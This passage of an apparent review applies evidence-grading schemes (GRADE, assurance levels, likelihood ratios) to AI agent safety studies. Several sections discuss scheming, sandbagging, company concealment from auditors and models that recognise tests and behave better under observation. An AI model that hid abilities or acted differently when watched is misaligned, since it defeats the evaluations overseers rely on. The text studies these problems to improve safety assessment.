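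In a literature search that collected 1,659 records, Naik and colleagues found only two schemes besides AgentStripes that weight an agent's score by its evidence. The Agent Maturity Compass, an open-source industry tool, sorts evidence into tiers, and a maturity model from the security training organisation SANS caps scores according to the evidence. Neither has peer-reviewed validation. The ML Test Score, an older scheme for machine-learning systems in general, gives half credit for a manual test and full credit for an automated one.

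### Assurance levels, for a company

A repository check can't reveal what a company keeps out of the repository. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable AI systems. A level describes how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could in principle report with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

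| Level | Time and access | What auditors can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions and a little internal information | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; partial access to model internals, company records and staff interviews | Problems in areas they didn't sample; long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
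| AAL-3, high | Several years; full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Extremely sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the highest level reached in current practice. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026 and thought the two highest levels might follow in 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily. They stressed that their cost estimates were very uncertain.

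The scheme's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a system could reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At that level, auditors largely take the company's word for everything they can't test. At AAL-2, they reproduce some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers get. GRADE has a category for unwelcome results that a sponsor withholds, but none specifically for a sponsor that shows investigators a different product from the one it sells. A panel grading advice about agents could therefore use the levels to record how much a developer's study depends on the developer's honesty.

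An honest and thorough investigation can still produce a result that fits several explanations. The AALs don't include a rule for deciding how strongly such a result supports a particular claim.

### Weighing a result by confirmation

In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) weighed test results by asking whether each result was more expected if the claim was true than if it was false. This question is the starting point of confirmation theory. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use.

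The likelihood ratio puts a number on the comparison. For a safety test that an agent has passed, it is

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{safe})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unsafe})}$$

Suppose a safe agent passes a test 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one passes 10 per cent of the time. A safe agent is then 9.5 times as likely to pass (0.95 / 0.10), so a pass multiplies the odds that the agent is safe by 9.5. Someone who thought the agent equally likely to be safe or unsafe starts at odds of 1 to 1 and ends at 9.5 to 1, a probability of about 90 per cent that it is safe.

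If an unsafe agent passes 60 per cent of the time, the ratio is only about 1.6, and a pass raises the probability that the agent is safe from 50 to about 61 per cent. The two cases differ only in how often an unsafe agent would pass, which can't be determined from the agent's own score.

A failure on this weaker test is more informative than a pass. Safe agents fail it 5 per cent of the time and unsafe ones 40 per cent, so a failure lowers the probability of safety from 50 to about 11 per cent. If five such tests are independent, passing all five raises the probability to about 91 per cent, roughly the same as one pass on the better test. But if an unsafe agent passes because it recognises tests and behaves well during them, it will probably pass all five, and the last four passes add almost no evidence.

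The starting odds matter too. Someone who thinks an agent has only a 20 per cent chance of being safe would raise that to about 70 per cent if the agent passes the better test, so two people who agree on the strength of the evidence can still disagree about whether the agent is safe.

In its safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a model from 2025, Google DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that its developers didn't intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need both the stealth of a top human and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause such harm, and that test results showed Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't capable enough.

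Two of the six reviewers weighed those results by asking whether the tests measured the right abilities, whether the model had really done badly on them, and how far its poor performance would carry over to real use. They sorted their judgments into five categories: strong confirmation, moderate confirmation, weak confirmation, mixed or neutral, and disconfirmation.

They found moderate confirmation that the model doesn't robustly show top human-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind designed, but only weak confirmation that it lacks such stealth in deployment. For situational awareness, confirmation was likewise moderate for the behaviour the tests measured and weak for the broader claim. Under GRADE, the gap between the test tasks and deployment would count as indirectness.

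Barrett and colleagues also objected that DeepMind hadn't ruled out sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance on a test. A model that hides an ability gets the same poor score as one that lacks it, so the more likely sandbagging is, the closer the likelihood ratio gets to 1.

The reviewers gave no ratios in their main text. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether their results carried over to deployment. Good numbers would also have been hard to get. Measuring how often a model with top human-level stealth would fail DeepMind's tests requires such a model, and testers would have to know that it had the ability it was hiding.

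The two reviewers valued the process because it made them look at the evidence from different angles, and they recommend it if time permits, but they reported that "the outputs were not directly useful". This is fairly discouraging for the method, although it comes from one review whose most serious problems lay elsewhere.

One of those problems was DeepMind's premise that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, from which it inferred that an AI system would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers pointed to a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in July 2024, which involved no stealth but crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Their other main example, the trading firm Knight Capital, is less convincing. It lost more than $460 million after a bad software deployment in 2012, which is below the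 $1 billion threshold the reviewers themselves had set for severe financial harm.

The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard of a real deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or had meant it only as research.

### Claims about one system and advice for many

AgentStripes works well for a company that wants to know whether a particular purchasing agent can make payments without a person's approval. Evidence at E2 shows that the code contains an approval step, and evidence at E3 or above shows that the step works when the agent runs. An AAL-2 audit could also show that the developer follows its own release rules. The company could become very certain about this one agent without a comparison group.

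None of this would show that companies in general lose less money when they require approval, since the people approving payments may stop reading them. Showing that would take studies that compare similar agents with and without an approval step, and GRADE is the better scheme for rating those studies. Even with good evidence for the general advice, a buyer still needs evidence that a particular agent follows it. Naik and colleagues give the example of an approval step that is present in the code but that a setting switches off in production.

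Pooling many assessments of single agents doesn't produce a recommendation either. If 25 of 30 agents had an adequate approval step, a panel would learn that developers can build one, which helps show whether the advice is practical. To learn whether the step prevents harm, someone would have to compare incidents at companies with and without it.

Confirmation works for both kinds of claim because a grader can apply it to any result. If agents with narrow permissions did no harm in a benchmark, a panel could ask how likely that result would be if the permissions made no difference. It would be quite likely if the benchmark's attacks were weak. But confirmation has no rules for combining several outcomes or weighing costs, so it is more useful for checking the reasoning within a GRADE assessment than for replacing one.

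A panel that draws on several of these schemes should also note that "moderate" means different things in different schemes. In GRADE it describes confidence in an estimated effect, in AAL-2 the assurance an audit provides, and in the DeepMind review how strongly a result favours a claim. A moderate-assurance audit could therefore find only weak confirmation that an agent is safe.

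## Rating studies of AI agents

A panel can't rate the evidence for "monitor your agents' actions" as written, because the advice leaves out which agents to monitor, how to monitor them, and what should improve as a result. Most published advice on agents has this problem, so graders start by rewriting it.

### Turning advice into a claim

One common form of monitoring is a checker, a program that examines each action an agent proposes and blocks those that break a rule. A panel could rate a claim such as "For customer-service agents that can change orders and bookings, built on models released in 2026, adding a checker that has been given the company's rules produces an increase of at least 5 percentage points in the share of requests completed correctly and without a violation."

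Each part of this sentence determines which evidence counts. Studies of coding agents, or of customer-service agents that can only answer questions, would be indirect evidence. The comparison matters because a firm whose staff already approve every refund has less to gain from a checker than a firm whose agent pays refunds unsupervised. A panel advising firms with human approval should ask what a checker adds to that approval. The sentence includes the models' release date because results go out of date quickly.

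The 5-point threshold is a judgment about how much improvement would make a recommendation worth adopting. The panel should choose it before seeing any results, because almost any result can look like a success if the threshold is picked afterwards.

Agent studies most often go wrong in their choice of outcome measure. Blocked actions are easy to count because the checker logs them, but they are only a surrogate for the correct and safe work the company wants.

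### When blocked actions mislead

*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) measured both. It used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests from simulated airline and retail customers and must follow written rules, such as getting the customer's confirmation before an irreversible change. The study compared three designs: an agent that acts directly, one that plans each step and submits it to a checker, and a version of the second whose checker also has the company's rules. Two small open-weight models (ones anyone can download) each attempted 165 tasks three times under each design, for 2,970 runs in total.

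The checker caught as many as 94 per cent of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both correctly and safely.

| Model and setting | Safe completions, without → with checker | Completions that broke a rule, without → with checker |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 0.0% → 0.0% | 22.7% → 23.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 0.0% → 0.6% | 21.2% → 20.9% |
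| GLM-4-9B, airline | 0.7% → 4.7% | 28.0% → 20.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |

The 94 per cent comes from GPT-OSS-20B in the retail setting, but the share of tasks that this model completed by breaking a rule barely changed. On its own, the 94 per cent would wrongly suggest that the checker had nearly solved the problem. Sah and colleagues attribute the small change to the agents, which rarely found an acceptable way to finish a task after a block. Agents with checkers also processed 2.0 to 2.8 times as much text per task.

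Safe completions were close to zero without the checker and stayed the same or rose slightly with it, so these results don't show that the checker made the agents less safe. The agents with a checker also had a planning step, so any difference could be due to the planning. Comparing the two checkers is cleaner because they differed only in whether they had the rules. Adding the rules raised safe completions slightly in one of the four settings and lowered them slightly in the other three.

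A grader should also be careful with the 94 per cent figure, because the paper describes it as a share of rule-breaking actions in one place and as a share of runs in another.

### Nine claims graded with GRADE

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, made one of the few attempts to apply GRADE to agent safety. They reviewed 38 studies of how to write safety rules for agents, check agents' plans against them and enforce them. They then graded nine claims, rating two as moderate and seven as very low. Every claim started at high and lost one level for each type of problem, according to these triggers:

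| Reason to rate down | Trigger |
|---|---|
| Study limitations | No released code or test materials, only one model family, or no variance or confidence interval across runs |
| Inconsistency | Conflicting results from two or more independent studies or benchmarks |
| Indirectness | Only a simulated or narrow setting that differs materially from realistic deployment |
| Imprecision | Only one study, too few tasks, or no confidence interval |

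Written triggers are a real advantage, because anyone can check whether the reviewers followed them. Checking them does turn up several problems, though.

GRADE starts observational studies at low, so Dantas and colleagues' reason for starting at high doesn't work. They argue that a benchmark with fixed tasks and automatic scoring is closer to a controlled observational study than to an uncontrolled case series, which may be true but would only support starting at low. They tell readers who prefer to start at low to read every rating "one level down", but low is two levels below high. Starting at low would take both moderate claims to very low, the lowest rating, and all nine claims would then have the same rating.

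One of the moderate ratings also looks too generous by the review's own criteria. It supports the claim that no agent scores above 60 per cent for safety on comprehensive benchmarks. The evidence comes from *Agent-SafetyBench* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which tested 16 agents on 2,000 cases. All 349 test environments are simulated. Some imitate familiar tools such as email, but others imitate tools that nobody has built, including one for cloning minds. These conditions surely differ materially from realistic deployment, yet the review did not lower the rating for indirectness. Lowering it by one level would make it low. The moderate rating could be defended if the claim were only about those 16 agents on that benchmark, because the evidence would then be direct, but the claim would then only record the result of a 2024 test, which no developer needs graded.

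Other evidence is marked down twice for a single weakness. A missing confidence interval counts under both study limitations and imprecision, so a single simulated study without one loses three levels and is rated very low, however well it was otherwise done. Most agent studies are like this, so the seven very low ratings partly result from the overlap between the two criteria. The reviewers recognised this problem elsewhere and chose not to mark preprints down, because that would count the same weakness twice.

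The choice of claims is the biggest problem for anyone writing recommendations. Seven of the nine claims describe how well something performs, such as how quickly a program finds defects in an agent's workflow, and only two describe a measure making a difference. The reviewers gave a very low rating to one of the descriptive claims, that a monitor gave up to 15.84 seconds' warning of a violation in simulated driving. They didn't grade a finding from the same research that the monitor reduced unsafe behaviour by 65 per cent in household agents, although that is much closer to what a developer would want to know.

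One of the two comparative claims is that enforcement reduces the rate of safe completions, and its only support is the study by Sah and colleagues. Their numbers don't show a reduction. They fit better with the claim that a checker doesn't raise the rate by much, at least for two small models on one benchmark.

The nine ratings also depend on which studies the reviewers found. When they repeated their search in September 2026, they found 11 relevant studies that weren't among the 38.

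### Where a comparison should start

*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (Mai, Quy and colleagues, 2026) reviews 2,289 studies of routing, which is how an AI system decides which model, agent or part of a model should handle each piece of work. According to its methods section, evidence ratings start at high for descriptive findings and at low for claims that one approach outperforms another. But according to the caption above the ratings, they all start at high.

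Their ratings show that they started at high. Their best-supported comparison, about routing inside a single model, has two listed concerns (risk of bias and indirectness) and a final rating of low, which is two levels below high. If they had started at low, the same deductions would have given very low. Their other comparative ratings also fit a start at high, so in practice the two reviews began at the same level.

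Mai and colleagues still have a good reason for their rule, because they were comparing results across papers whose authors had each chosen their own baseline, tasks and computing budget. If one paper reports a 20 per cent gain and another 10 per cent, the difference may come entirely from those choices. Similarly, patients who choose a treatment can have different outcomes from those who don't because the patients themselves differ.

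That reason doesn't apply when one team runs the same agent on the same tasks with and without a safeguard. Like a randomised trial, such a comparison can reasonably start at high, as long as the grader then deducts fully for differences between the test and real work. A comparison assembled from separate papers should start at low.

By this rule, the corrected claim about checkers starts with a rating of high. It loses one level because the planning step was added along with the checker, and probably two more because small models served simulated customers. It ends at very low. Dantas and colleagues gave the same rating to a different claim, for partly different reasons.

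These starting levels don't really fit a failure rate reported on its own, because it involves no comparison. Such a rate is better judged by whether the test tasks are a fair sample of the work the agent will do.

### Unfair comparisons and AI judges

Mai and colleagues also built a tool for judging risk of bias in routing studies. They rated 48 per cent of the studies that divided tasks among several agents as having a high risk of bias, compared with 38 per cent of all the studies. The usual faults were incomplete reporting and unfair baselines. In most unfair comparisons, the new method had an advantage that the researchers didn't account for, such as a larger budget. The same mistake is easy to make when testing agent safeguards. An agent with a checker gets twice the computing and an extra chance to correct itself, so the fair comparison may be with an unchecked agent that gets the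 same extra computing.

Across the whole review, 75 per cent of empirical reports included no repeated runs or measure of variation. Among those that used pretrained language models, 95 per cent didn't address contamination, the possibility that a model saw the test during training. A model that saw a safety test during training could have learned the right behaviour for those cases but not for similar ones.

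Many studies also rely on an AI model to judge whether an agent behaved safely. In *SayDo*, Alt (2026) checked such a judge by labelling 50 of the 12,658 answers without seeing the judge's verdicts. They agreed on 48. The judge had called the other two unsafe, and Alt hadn't.

A judge's error rate of 4 per cent matters more when failures are rare than when they are common. If an agent fails on 1 per cent of tasks, and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags 4 per cent of the safe runs, the measured failure rate will be about 5 per cent. Four out of five flagged failures will be false alarms, so a safeguard that eliminated every real failure would seem to reduce failures by only a fifth.

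General-purpose AI judges may be less accurate than judges trained for a particular benchmark. Zhang and colleagues trained a judge for their benchmark and found it about 15 per cent more accurate than GPT-4o, a widely used model at the time. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators in its *Best Practice* guidance to compare an AI judge with human judgments on a representative sample. The guidance formally excludes tests of agents, although the network thinks many of its practices apply to them. When a program can check the system's final state, such as whether money was transferred, a grader should prefer that check to a judge's opinion.

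### Tests that models recognise

Unlike a drug in a trial, a language model can often tell that it is being tested. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warned in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models increasingly distinguish tests from real deployment and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They showed the models 413 records from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each record came from a test. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest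 model did best.

Models can recognise tests when asked to, but this doesn't show that they check for tests unprompted or act differently as a result. If they do, the test results can be biased in either direction. A model may behave well because it thinks someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing in a simulation has consequences.

Bharadwaj describes research by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the output of newer open-weight models more often includes statements that the model is being tested. The research also found that this inflates the models' measured safety. The size of the effect is uncertain. In experiments on eight open-weight models, inserting or deleting such statements changed answers only slightly.

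A single rate of test awareness also obscures differences between kinds of awareness. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) distinguishes several ways models frame the idea that they are in a test, and links them to different behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on 37 open models, concludes that safety claims from benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured. A model may also act on a suspicion that it never writes down, and *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* points out that reading the model's output will then miss it. A study that finds no mention of a test in its transcripts has therefore ruled out only the awareness that models write down.

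Agents that recognise a test may behave better than they would in real use, which can distort a comparison even if it affects both sides equally. Suppose an agent with broad permissions would do something harmful on 10 per cent of real tasks, and one with narrow permissions on 5 per cent. If both cause harm only a fifth as often in tests, the benchmark will show rates of 2 per cent and 1 per cent. Narrow permissions still halve the risk, but the measured reduction is 1 percentage point instead of 5, so a panel that requires a reduction of at least 2 points would wrongly reject them.

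Under GRADE, this is a form of indirectness, and a grader should count it only in that domain. Researchers can reduce it by making tests look more like ordinary work. In early versions of SayDo, models that met a hazard straight away often suspected they were being tested, so Alt placed one or two harmless tasks before each dangerous one.

### Simulated tools and single models

SayDo also shows how much a result can depend on the test's format. Each of its eleven tasks pairs an ordinary instruction with a danger in the scene. In one, someone asks a robot to clear a knife off a cutting board when the only free surface is a child's toy box. Alt gave six models the same tasks in six formats, from a chat about an imagined robot to step-by-step control of a simulated robot arm. The rate of unsafe actions rose from 14 per cent in chat to 47 per cent in the simulator, and for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash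 it rose from 2 per cent to 80 per cent.

In 73 per cent of the unsafe runs, the model pointed out the hazard before going ahead. A test of whether models can spot hazards would therefore have missed most of the unsafe runs, because spotting a hazard is another surrogate outcome.

A panel advising on robots should not rely on chat tests, and it should probably rate down simulator results too, since nobody has shown that a simulated arm's behavior predicts a real arm's. The same goes for results from simulated email accounts and payment systems. Simulations can still provide direct enough evidence for claims about something they reproduce exactly, such as whether a permission setting blocks a particular command. Their evidence is much less direct for claims about how often customers will make unusual requests.

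Similarly, a safeguard that stops a fixed set of known attacks may do much worse against attackers who study it and adapt.

The average increase in SayDo combines two very different results. The three open-weight models became more dangerous by 65 percentage points on average, while the three closed models (available only through their developers) showed no measurable change, with an estimated drop of 1 point and an interval from a drop of 13 to a rise of 8. Testing only one group would have led to a confident and quite different conclusion.

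Under GRADE's usual test for subgroups, which asks for a plausible reason and a direction predicted in advance, the split between open and closed models is only a hypothesis about why the results conflict. Whether a developer publishes a model's weights doesn't obviously affect how the model controls a robot, and three models of each type is a small sample. A panel could report the results model by model, rather than rating open and closed models separately, and rate down any claim about agents in general for inconsistency.

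When a body of evidence covers only one model family, it can't show conflicting results between families, so the absence of conflict shouldn't reassure anyone. Dantas and colleagues marked down only one of their nine claims for inconsistency, and it was the one with the most studies behind it. If a claim rests on one study, there are no other results to conflict with it, so the lack of replication has to count under another criterion. Dantas and colleagues counted it as imprecision, but a single study can be very precise if it is large enough. Indirectness is a better criterion because the grader doesn't know whether the result holds for other models.

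### How much a clean record proves

Developers often report that an agent completed a set of test runs without a failure. To see what this is worth, suppose the true failure rate is *p* and the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean record would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

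$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For 30 clean runs this gives 9.5 per cent, so the agent could still fail nearly one time in ten. For 300 it gives 1.0 per cent, which would still allow 100 failures a day if the agent handles 10,000 tasks daily. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives approximately the same results. Showing that an agent fails less than once in 10,000 tasks would therefore take about 30,000 clean runs.

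These bounds are too optimistic for most agent tests, because the runs aren't independent. Suppose the 300 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each. If the agent handles a task safely once, it will probably do so again, so most of the repeats add little. A standard correction divides the number of runs by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where *m* is the number of repeats per task and ρ measures how alike the repeats are, from 0 (no more alike than runs of different tasks) to 1 (identical). With 30 repeats and a ρ of 0.5, the divisor is 15.5, so 300 runs are worth about 19 and the upper bound is about 14 per cent. If the repeats always come out the same, 300 runs are worth only ten, and the bound is 26 per cent. A record without failures can't reveal ρ, so the grader has to borrow a value from similar tests or assume a high one.

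SayDo includes 11,480 runs, but the ten repeats of each task differ only in the randomness of the model's output, so Alt rightly based the main statistics on the eleven tasks. The rise from chat to simulator was 33 percentage points, with an interval from 22 to 43, and it appeared in all eleven tasks. If the format made no difference and each task were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eleven changing in the same direction would be 2 in 2,048, or about 0.001. But eleven tasks were too few to establish which change of format was responsible. Of the individual steps between formats, only the switch from a written description to an image had a clear effect.

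Repeating tasks can also give a false impression of precision even when a study reports its uncertainty. Sah and colleagues attach standard errors to their completion rates, but these reflect only variation across three rounds of the same tasks, not variation across tasks, shops or models. They also appear to be mislabelled standard deviations. One safe completion in 150 airline runs is a rate of 0.7 per cent. Across three rounds, the standard deviation is 1.2 and the standard error is 0.7, but the paper reports 1.2 as the standard error.

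A large and varied set of tasks still tests only one agent. Running that agent 300 times is more like measuring one patient 300 times than treating 300 patients. Real deployments differ in their instructions, tools, data and users, and repeated runs of one setup capture none of that variation. Deployments that share a model can also fail together if someone finds a new attack or the developer releases a bad update. A claim about deployments in general needs a sample of deployments, and a grader who has evidence from only one should say so and lower the rating.

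### Unpublished failures and developers' own tests

Agent research has no register like the one that revealed the unpublished antidepressant trials. A developer can test a safeguard privately as many times as it likes and publish only the best result. Dantas and colleagues didn't score publication bias for any claim because their search couldn't detect it. They also didn't record who had funded the studies, on the grounds that their review was about technical content.

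Mai and colleagues found some indirect signs of the problem. Reports in named journals or conferences claimed better quality more often than preprints did (79 per cent against 74 per cent), and the difference remained after adjusting for routing type and year. There was no such difference for savings in computing. More than a fifth of all reports gave results for quality but not efficiency, while fewer than 2 per cent did the reverse. However, nearly half described at least one worse or mixed outcome, so researchers don't hide every disappointing result. These figures don't measure how many whole studies never appeared.

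Most of the reports in that review propose a new method, so its inventors usually also chose the baseline and ran the test. The same is true of many agent safeguards. The inventors' involvement is a reason to look for particular faults, but it isn't a good reason by itself to lower a rating, because inventors know their system best and may test it more competently than an outsider would.

One such fault is adjusting a safeguard until it does well on a set of cases, then reporting its score on those cases. A closely related error is tuning a model's prompts and settings on the data used for the final results, which the International Network calls one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this kind of testing. The Network recommends setting aside cases that nobody looks at until the tuning is over.

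A panel can ask a developer whether it held back a set of test cases while tuning the safeguard, how many versions of the safeguard it tried, and whether it has published every completed test. If the developer can't or won't answer, the panel has grounds to lower the study's rating and can explain why in one line. Selective publication belongs under publication bias, and tuning on the test cases belongs under risk of bias, so that neither problem lowers the rating by two levels.

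## Rating recommendations that rest on expert opinion

For many recommendations about AI agents, a panel looking for studies will find only expert opinion. Medical panels have faced this problem for decades. Some count expert opinion as weak evidence, and others don't count it as evidence at all.

### Two medical answers

The older schemes rank expert opinion lowest but still count it, mostly for practical reasons. Doctors have to treat rare diseases even when no one has run a trial, and a specialist with 20 years' experience of a disease probably knows something about it. According to *What kind of systematic review should I conduct?*, a guide for reviewers, opinion alone can be the best available evidence when there are no studies, as long as reviewers gather it systematically and openly.

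JBI's *Evidence from expert opinion* quotes David Sackett, a founder of evidence-based medicine, who complained that experts' views persuade people more than the science justifies because others defer to experts and stop challenging them.

GRADE's developers have a different objection, which is that opinion is an interpretation of evidence and so can't also be a kind of evidence. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman (2019), in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines*, give the example of a surgeon who has operated on 100 men with prostate cancer, none of whom died of it. The surgeon's report of those cases is evidence, but "prostatectomy is effective" is an opinion. The report is weak evidence because it doesn't show how many of the men would have survived without surgery, but the rest of the panel can see that weakness. Similarly, an engineer who says "narrow permissions work" gives a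 panel nothing to examine without also reporting what happened, such as "we ran 40 agents with narrow permissions for a year and recorded two incidents".

Critics usually complain that GRADE's treatment of expert opinion leaves panels with nothing to grade. *The Semmelweis Framework* (Nagavci, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) reports that 42 per cent of organisations using GRADE still rely on expert opinion when evidence is scarce. GRADE has no label for such advice, so panels may present it as based on low-certainty evidence, and readers can't tell that it came from the panel's own judgment.

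This is a good argument for a label, but it doesn't show that opinion is evidence. Many of the older schemes also blur the difference between opinion and evidence by putting opinion and weak studies on the same level. GRADE's distinction is the better starting point, provided the panel says when it has only opinions.

Forsyth (2019) responded to Schünemann and colleagues in *What is opinion and what is evidence?* by pointing to the common belief that the best clinicians have reliable judgment as well as knowledge. That may well be true, but a panel can tell whose judgment is reliable only by comparing past judgments with what happened.

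Calling a guideline "consensus-based" does not help either. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2019) point out in *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines* that every panel needs consensus, even one with excellent trials, because someone still has to weigh the benefits against the harms.

### How much of medicine rests on opinion

Cardiology has more trials than most fields, and researchers have audited its guidelines repeatedly. The main audits are *Scientific evidence underlying the ACC/AHA clinical practice guidelines* (Tricoci and colleagues, 2009); *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association...* (Fanaroff, Califf and colleagues, 2019); and *Rigour of development of European Society of Cardiology, American College of Cardiology...* (Gomes, Ahuja and colleagues, 2025). In the table, level A means several randomised trials or one large one,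 and level C is the lowest.

| Audit | Guidelines | Recommendations | Level A | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricoci and colleagues, American | 16 | 2,711 | 12% | 46% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, American | 26 | 2,930 | 8.5% | 41.5% |
| Fanaroff and colleagues, European | 25 | 3,399 | 14% | 55% |
| Gomes and colleagues, both | 76 | 10,923 | 14% | 46% |

The European definition of level C, as given in *Assessing the efficacy of the ESC 2025 guidelines*, includes small studies, retrospective studies and registries as well as expert opinion. The two later audits are inaccurate in describing it simply as expert opinion. In the 2025 European guideline on heart disease in pregnancy, 186 of the 208 recommendations are level C, but the rating doesn't show how many of them rest on opinion alone. The percentages in the table are therefore better read as upper limits on the share that do.

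*Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* (Nagavci, Schwingshackl and colleagues, 2024) examined 66 guidelines, of which 32 allowed expert opinion. In those 32, about 30 per cent of recommendations rested on opinion or on a level of evidence that included it. Guidelines that allowed opinion made more recommendations (49 on average, against 19) and were much less likely to report assessing the studies' risk of bias (19 per cent against 78). The comparison can't establish whether allowing opinion makes panels careless, because all the guidelines that didn't allow it used GRADE, which requires a risk-of-bias assessment anyway.

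Guideline panels often label a recommendation as expert opinion when it rests on other evidence. *What does expert opinion in guidelines mean?* (Ponce et al., 2017) examined 69 guidelines that used the term and found it attached to 907 of 2,390 recommendations. For 91 per cent of these, the panel gave no reason for the label. When the researchers could identify the evidence, it was mostly indirect, and much of it came from randomised trials.

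The manuals that panels follow use the term "expert opinion" just as loosely. Nagavci, Gáspár and Lakatos (2025) reviewed 98 of them in *Defining expert opinion in clinical guidelines* and found that it could refer to clinical experience, indirect evidence, low-quality studies, reasoning from mechanisms or formal testimony. When a recommendation about agents is labelled "expert opinion", a grader should therefore ask what the experts relied on, because there may be a study to rate.

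### Collecting what experts have seen

When there are no studies, the experts' own observations may be the only evidence. Schünemann and colleagues suggest collecting them on a written form before the panel meets. They did this for a guideline on catastrophic antiphospholipid syndrome, a rare illness in which clots form in several organs at once. Experts reported how many patients they had seen and estimated how well various treatments had worked. The panel treated the combined answers like a case series and rated their certainty as very low because of the risk of bias and the small numbers.

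Even this form involved some opinion, since estimating a treatment's effect requires judging what would have happened without it. Mustafa and colleagues (2021), in *GRADE notes*, kept closer to observations. Their panel on blood clots in children had 26 questions, 12 of which had little or no usable published evidence. For those 12, they surveyed the panel members about cases and outcomes rather than their opinions. The GRADE Working Group (2021) notes that a survey also prevents the loudest people from dominating.

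Memory is a weak point of any such survey, because experts tend to remember striking cases. *Enhancing rare disease guideline development with real-world data* (Irvine, van der Kamp and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to replace memory with data from a patient registry. For a guideline on omphalocele, a birth defect in which abdominal organs protrude through the abdominal wall, the researchers gave experts the registry data and asked them to rate each treatment from large harm to large benefit. The registry had usable data for seven of the guideline's 12 questions, and the ratings influenced four recommendations. In the other cases the panel disregarded the ratings because there were too few patients or because the registry didn't record why doctors had chosen a treatment. Without those reasons, the raw outcomes can mislead, since doctors may give the gentler treatment to sicker babies.

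Companies that run agents are better placed than most clinicians in one respect, because their systems can log every action. A form for agent safeguards could ask for the following:

| Item | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Number of deployments, dates and model versions | Incidents mean little without a total |
| Incidents with and without the safeguard | Provides a comparison, if one exists |
| How staff would have noticed an incident | No reports may mean that nobody was looking |
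| Logs or memory | Memory favours striking cases |
| Which deployments these were | Two experts may report the same one |
| Employer, funding, products and publications | Reveals financial and intellectual interests |

Experts can also supply facts about costs and practicality. At a World Health Organization meeting on cervical screening, a panel considered whether nurses should carry out a treatment that doctors often performed. The panel learned that junior doctors earned less than nurses in some countries, so a strong recommendation for nurses could have reduced access there. The organisers asked members to share what they knew about salaries so that everyone had the same information and the guideline could record it. A panel on AI agent safety might similarly ask how many approval requests an employee receives in a day.

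When a panel needs a forecast, such as how many attacks a new safeguard will stop, one common method is a Delphi process. Experts answer separately and anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier to disagree with someone senior. However, answers can converge because people dislike being outliers, so a panel should keep the first-round answers and not treat later agreement as confirmation.

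Calibration questions test whether an expert's confidence is justified. The panel asks the expert to forecast quantities that the panel knows and the expert doesn't, such as the results of a finished but unpublished test. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90 per cent confident in each, about 18 should contain the right answer. An expert who gets only ten right is far too confident, since a well-calibrated one would do that badly less than once in 100,000 times if the questions were independent. The panel can then give that expert's forecasts less weight or widen the ranges.

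Asking agent specialists to forecast the results of the checker experiment by Sah and colleagues before its publication would have been a good test. A specialist who knew only how many rule-breaking actions the checker caught might have forecast a large rise in safe completions, but there was hardly any. Poor forecasts on such questions would be a reason for caution about relying on a specialist's opinion, though good ones wouldn't prove that the specialist can forecast rare disasters.

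### What 76 experts said about 27 measures

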